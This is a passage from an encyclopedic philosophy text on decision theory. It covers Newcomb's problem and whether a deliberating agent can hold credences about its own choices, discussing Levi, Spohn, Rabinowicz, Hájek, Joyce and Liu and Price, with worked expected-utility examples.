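V-maximizers who foresee this spend the $2,000, take the box for free and lose $1,000 on average. U-maximizers look at the light, take the box for free and gain $1,000 on average. Because of the coin, both groups have the same opportunities, so Wells concludes that this time the poorer players are irrational. An evidential theorist might instead attribute the loss to the problem's two stages, since V-maximizers pay only to stop themselves making a later choice they now hope to avoid, and the original Newcomb's problem has no such choice.

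Lewis's proof also depends on an assumption about deliberation. Someone had suggested to him that a player could be certain of choosing V-rationally, and so certain of taking both boxes. One-boxing would then have a credence of 0, x would be undefined, and the first contradiction would disappear. Lewis answered that a player who is still deliberating is not yet certain what they will do, most plausibly because they are unsure which standard of rationality they will follow. Levi went further and objected to deliberating players having any credences about their own acts, a position he defended in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007).

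## Whether a deliberating agent can predict their own choice

Lewis's abstract for "Levi Against U-Maximization" does not mention Levi's objection to act credences, and most of the arguments about it came after Lewis's note. But the objection could be a more serious problem for U-maximization than the charge of contradiction. If Levi is right, an agent who knows how accurate the predictor is should not have a credence of 0.7 about the prediction either.

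### The weak and strong theses

Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz distinguished two versions of this idea in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). The weak thesis is that agents do not assign a credence of 0 or 1 to any option they are choosing among. The strong thesis is that they do not assign those options any credence at all.

Levi holds the strong thesis but thinks the weak one should be about certainty. He requires every option to be a *serious possibility*, meaning it is compatible with everything the agent is certain of. An option can meet this requirement and still have a credence of 0. For example, if you tossed a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads could fail to settle at one half, even though the probability of that is 0. But someone who is *certain* that they won't take both boxes is no longer choosing whether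 to take them.

The strong thesis covers only the choice an agent is making now. Levi lets people assign credences to other people's choices and to their own future choices. A deliberating agent can also have conditional credences, such as 0.9 that the opaque box is full given that they take only that box.

Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis before Levi did. In a 1977 passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Spohn argued that act credences play no part in a decision, because the agent "chooses the act he likes most – be its probability as it may". He concluded that it makes no sense to attribute such credences to the agent.

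In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek uses a choice of wine to show an odd consequence of the thesis. In the afternoon, you may think you are as likely to order red as white. According to the thesis, you must lose this credence when you start deliberating at dinner, and you can have one again once you have decided. But starting to deliberate gives you no new evidence about the wine. Rabinowicz suggests that defenders could say the credence remains but is screened off from the part of the mind that makes the choice. He doesn't see why it would need screening off if it does no harm.

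### From the prediction to the choice

In the earlier examples, a credence of 0.7 that the predictor foresaw one-boxing committed the agent to an act credence of 0.75. An endnote in Rabinowicz's paper gives the general formula. For an act A and any event E that is correlated with it,

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)]

With the earlier figures, this is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

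An agent who knows the correlation therefore can't have a credence in E without having one in A, and the strong thesis rules out both. For example, suppose Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. The strong thesis implies that while he deliberates, he can't have a credence that she will worry.

Levi applies this to Newcomb's problem, but he takes "good predictor" to mean that the choice probably matches the prediction. With 90% matching and the same 0.7, the agent's credence in one-boxing is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. To calculate V, the agent needs the probability that the opaque box is full given one-boxing, which is 0.63 / 0.66, or about 0.955. That calculation uses the 0.7, which together with the matching rate implies a credence in one-boxing. Levi concludes that if deliberation crowds out prediction, such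 predicaments "are not proper decision problems" and provide no cases where the causal theory conflicts with its rivals.

This seems right for the version of the problem he describes, but it doesn't apply to the usual one. If the agent knows how accurate the predictor is given each choice, the formula for V uses the 0.9 and 0.1 directly, and the agent needs no credence about the prediction or the act. Levi can't object to those conditional credences, because the versions of expected utility theory that he thinks survive his thesis use the probabilities of consequences given each option. Those versions favour one-boxing, while the dominance argument, which uses no credences, favours two-boxing.

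Levi challenges causal theorists who say they can do without act credences. If they can, he asks, how does their theory ever disagree with standard expected utility theory, and "why all the fuss?" One answer is that the two theories disagree about the usual version of Newcomb's problem.

If Levi's thesis is right, the agent cannot accept 90% reliability in both senses at once. As Rabinowicz points out, conditional credences in both directions determine the unconditional ones. Let a be the agent's credence that they will one-box, and p their credence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Then a = 0.1 + 0.8p and p = 0.1 + 0.8a, so both must equal 0.5. The agent would then have a credence about their own act without ever having considered how likely they were to one-box.

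### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn and Levi also argued from bets. Many philosophers measure a credence by the price at which someone would buy or sell a bet. If $70 is your fair price for a bet that pays $100 if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.7. The ratio of price to payout is your *betting rate*.

Spohn argued that nobody has a betting rate for their own current options. Rabinowicz illustrates this with an agent who prefers b to a by 4 units of utility. A bet on a that costs 10 and pays 15 offers a gain of 5, which makes a the better choice, so the agent should take the bet and do a. A bet on a that costs 4 and pays 6 offers a gain of only 2, so the agent should decline it and do b. The ratio of price to payout is two-thirds in both cases, so whether the agent should take the bet depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds.

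Rabinowicz objects that the agent should take the first bet only if they are sure they would then do a. To be sure of that, they would have to be certain of their own rationality. But an agent who was certain of choosing rationally, and could work out what was rational, would also be certain of not choosing the other options, which the weak thesis rules out.

Levi's argument, as he restated it in 2007, begins with an agent who prefers a to b. Say that a is worth 10 to them and b is worth 6. Somebody offers them a bet that pays 5 if they choose a. They now have four options instead of two, since they can combine either act with accepting or refusing the bet. If the bet costs the full 5, the options are worth:

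| | Accept the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a | 10 + 5 − 5 = 10 | 10 |
| Choose b | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 |

At any price below 5, the agent's best option is to accept the bet and choose a. At exactly 5, that option ties with refusing the bet and choosing a. Above 5, the agent should refuse. The most they should pay is therefore 5, the whole payout, so their betting rate for a is 1. If credences are betting rates, their credence that they will choose a is also 1. Levi adds that because the highest price they should pay is exactly 5, they must be absolutely certain that they will choose a.

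Since the agent is certain of choosing a, b is not a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis it is no longer one of their options. The same happens whenever an agent prefers some options to others. If a and b are equally good and c is worse, the agent will pay the full price for a bet on "a or b", and c is no longer an option. The only options left are always the *admissible* ones, which the rules of rational choice permit, so the rules have nothing to exclude. Levi accepts that someone can coherently regard themselves as having only one option, but he thinks that rules of choice should sometimes rule something out. He therefore gives up the assumption that the agent has credences about a and b.

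Rabinowicz replied that being willing to bet on a *while doing a* is different from being willing to bet on a. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be prepared to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but they won't be prepared to accelerate if they aren't sure they will swerve. Likewise, someone who has any doubt that they will do a shouldn't pay the full 5 for a bet that can't make them a profit.

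Levi answered that such doubts cannot arise. Accepting the bet and doing a is by hypothesis a single option, and agents who have an option believe they will carry it out if they choose it. If they consider the bet separately, as something whose outcome they can only wait for, they are not deliberating between a and b, and Levi accepts that they can have a credence about the outcome.

That is a good defence of the table, but it makes the price of 5 look less like a measure of belief. The agent would pay it because they prefer a and can make sure of getting it. Levi says that the betting rate in this situation "does not reveal a degree of belief" that a will be done. Rabinowicz agrees, and infers that credences and betting rates can differ. Hájek gives an example, not involving a choice, in which a bet would change the credence it was supposed to measure. He is confident that he will fall asleep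 tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it.

Rabinowicz also describes a way to measure act credences that avoids this problem in principle. The agent commits to a bet on their own act at a fixed price, without knowing whether they will have to buy or sell it. Suppose their credence in the act is 0.75 and the bet pays $100. At a price of $60, they would have an expected loss of $15 if they had to sell, and at $90 they would have the same expected loss if they had to buy. Only at $75 is there no expected loss either way, so an agent who judges options by their lowest expected utility will accept the commitment only at that price. The method is fragile, because an agent who suspected that they would have to buy would have an extra motive to do the act. Another problem, which Rabinowicz acknowledges, is that Levi's own rule for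 choice under uncertainty would require the agent to refuse the commitment.

Hájek attacks the later steps of Levi's argument. Rational people needn't be certain that they will choose rationally. Even if they are certain, they may not have worked out yet which option is rational, and that is often why they are deliberating. You can also be certain that you won't order the white wine and still be able to order it. Levi can insist that an "option" has to be compatible with what the agent is certain of, but then it is less worrying if the options shrink to the admissible ones, because the rules of choice can still confirm that the agent was right to dismiss the rest.

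### Whether act credences are any use

If credences can differ from betting rates, the betting argument does not show that act credences are impossible. By 2007 Levi did not claim that they were impossible. He called them a "useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", because an agent can't use them to calculate expected values. This is close to Spohn's original argument.

Rabinowicz suggests that predicting their own choice could help an agent decide what to think about. If an option looks unattractive and you are unlikely to choose it, you needn't spend much time on it. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) gives an example that points to a more important use. Half the players in Newcomb's problem take one box with a probability of 0.8, and the other half with a probability of 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart will be right 80% of the time.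 But a player who knows this, and has settled on 0.8, can work out that the opaque box is full however the randomizing turns out. For this player V favours two-boxing by $1,000, whereas 80% accuracy would normally make it favour one-boxing by $599,000. Levi could reply that the player chose to randomize, and that the result is no longer up to them. That would save the strong thesis, but it would not cover players who merely notice that they are leaning towards one box.

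Psychologists can find act credences useful too. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) models people's choices in a Newcomb-type problem by giving each participant an "anticipated action" as well as an actual one. In the model, participants who see more coherence between the two reason more evidentially. The model is descriptive, unlike Levi's thesis, which is about how people should choose.

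### Joyce's reply and the charge of talking past each other

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, defended the causal theory by arguing that it does not force agents to predict their own acts, and that agents need beliefs about their acts anyway to be agents.

He is right that the formula for U includes no act credences. In Newcomb's problem, they come from the description of the case. Anyone who accepts the predictor's 90% accuracy and has a credence about the prediction is committed to an act credence, whether they maximize U, V or neither.

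Joyce also claims that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. As an option comes to look better, the agent becomes more confident that they will choose it, and when they are certain, they have decided. Gaining confidence for this reason would be wishful thinking if the belief didn't make itself true. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. Joyce thinks these beliefs help explain what causes people to act, but don't justify the act.

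In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) argue that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. They start from Frank Ramsey's theory of the 1920s, which defines credences by the gambles an agent would accept. They compare the gambles to a bank of switches that the agent can turn on or off. The pattern of settings reveals what the agent believes about the weather, the trains and so on. A further gamble on how the agent will set one of the switches just adds a prize for setting it that way, so it reveals nothing about belief. On Ramsey's definition, then, an agent has no credences about their own acts while deliberating. But one could easily change the definition, for example by giving the agent a digital assistant that predicts their choices from their past behaviour and counting its probabilities as the agent's own.

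According to Liu and Price, Joyce counts an intention as involving a belief about what one will do, while Ramsey and Levi do not, though they agree on much else. Joyce holds that free agents can ignore their prior evidence about what they are likely to do. Liu and Price explain this by the way people answer questions about themselves. If you ask someone reading a menu whether they will have the soup, they will normally think about the soup, not about how often they have ordered it. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, likewise describes the thesis as concerning whether deliberators may take such evidence into account.

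This seems to settle much of the argument over whether act credences exist, but not what to say about Newcomb's problem. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues from the agent's freedom to believe what they like about their own acts, and concludes that Newcomb problems are genuine counterexamples to evidential decision theory. Levi concludes that they aren't proper decision problems.

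### Whether U can do without act credences

In Newcomb's problem, a U-maximizer can choose without predicting their own choice because, as Neal observes, dominance makes it unnecessary to calculate U. Suppose the agent knows that the predictor is 90% accurate but has no act credence. Any act credence from 0 to 1 would put their credence in a one-boxing prediction between 0.1 and 0.9. The U of one-boxing would then lie between $100,000 and $900,000, and the U of two-boxing would be $1,000 higher. The agent therefore knows to two-box without knowing the exact U of either act. Levi might not allow even this range, since the strong thesis permits no probability distribution over the acts, but the dominance argument doesn't need one.

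Some problems have no dominant act. Joyce's *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) discusses Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case. You are aiming a gun at King Alfred. Killing him would bring a golden age, worth 10, but if you shoot and miss, he will have you tortured, worth −10. Refraining is worth 0. Among people like you, 30% have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10% of those without it.

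If your credence that you have the lesion is 0.3, then

U(shooting) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

and shooting seems to be the better choice. But the same figures give you a credence of only 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28 that you will shoot. Joyce points out that if you expect to do what maximizes U, you now have a reason to think you will shoot after all. That makes it more likely that you have the lesion, which lowers the U of shooting. He thinks you should act only when these adjustments have come to an end. They do so when your credence in the lesion reaches 0.5, at which point both acts have a U of 0 and you may do either.

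A U-maximizer who accepted Levi's strong thesis could not do this calculation. Calculating U requires a credence about the lesion, and any such credence would bring with it a credence about shooting, which the thesis rules out. Hájek makes this point about all cases in which acts are correlated with dependency hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem you can choose by dominance without the missing credence, but here shooting is better if you lack the lesion and worse if you have it, so dominance does not settle the choice.

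Levi would say that this isn't a proper decision problem either, at least as Joyce describes it. But if you knew only that 75% of the people who shoot have the lesion, as the figures above imply, the kind of expected utility theory that Levi accepts could use this directly. Shooting would have a value of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5, so you should refrain. Joyce would let you shoot once your credences had settled, so he and Levi disagree about what you may do as well as about what to call a belief.
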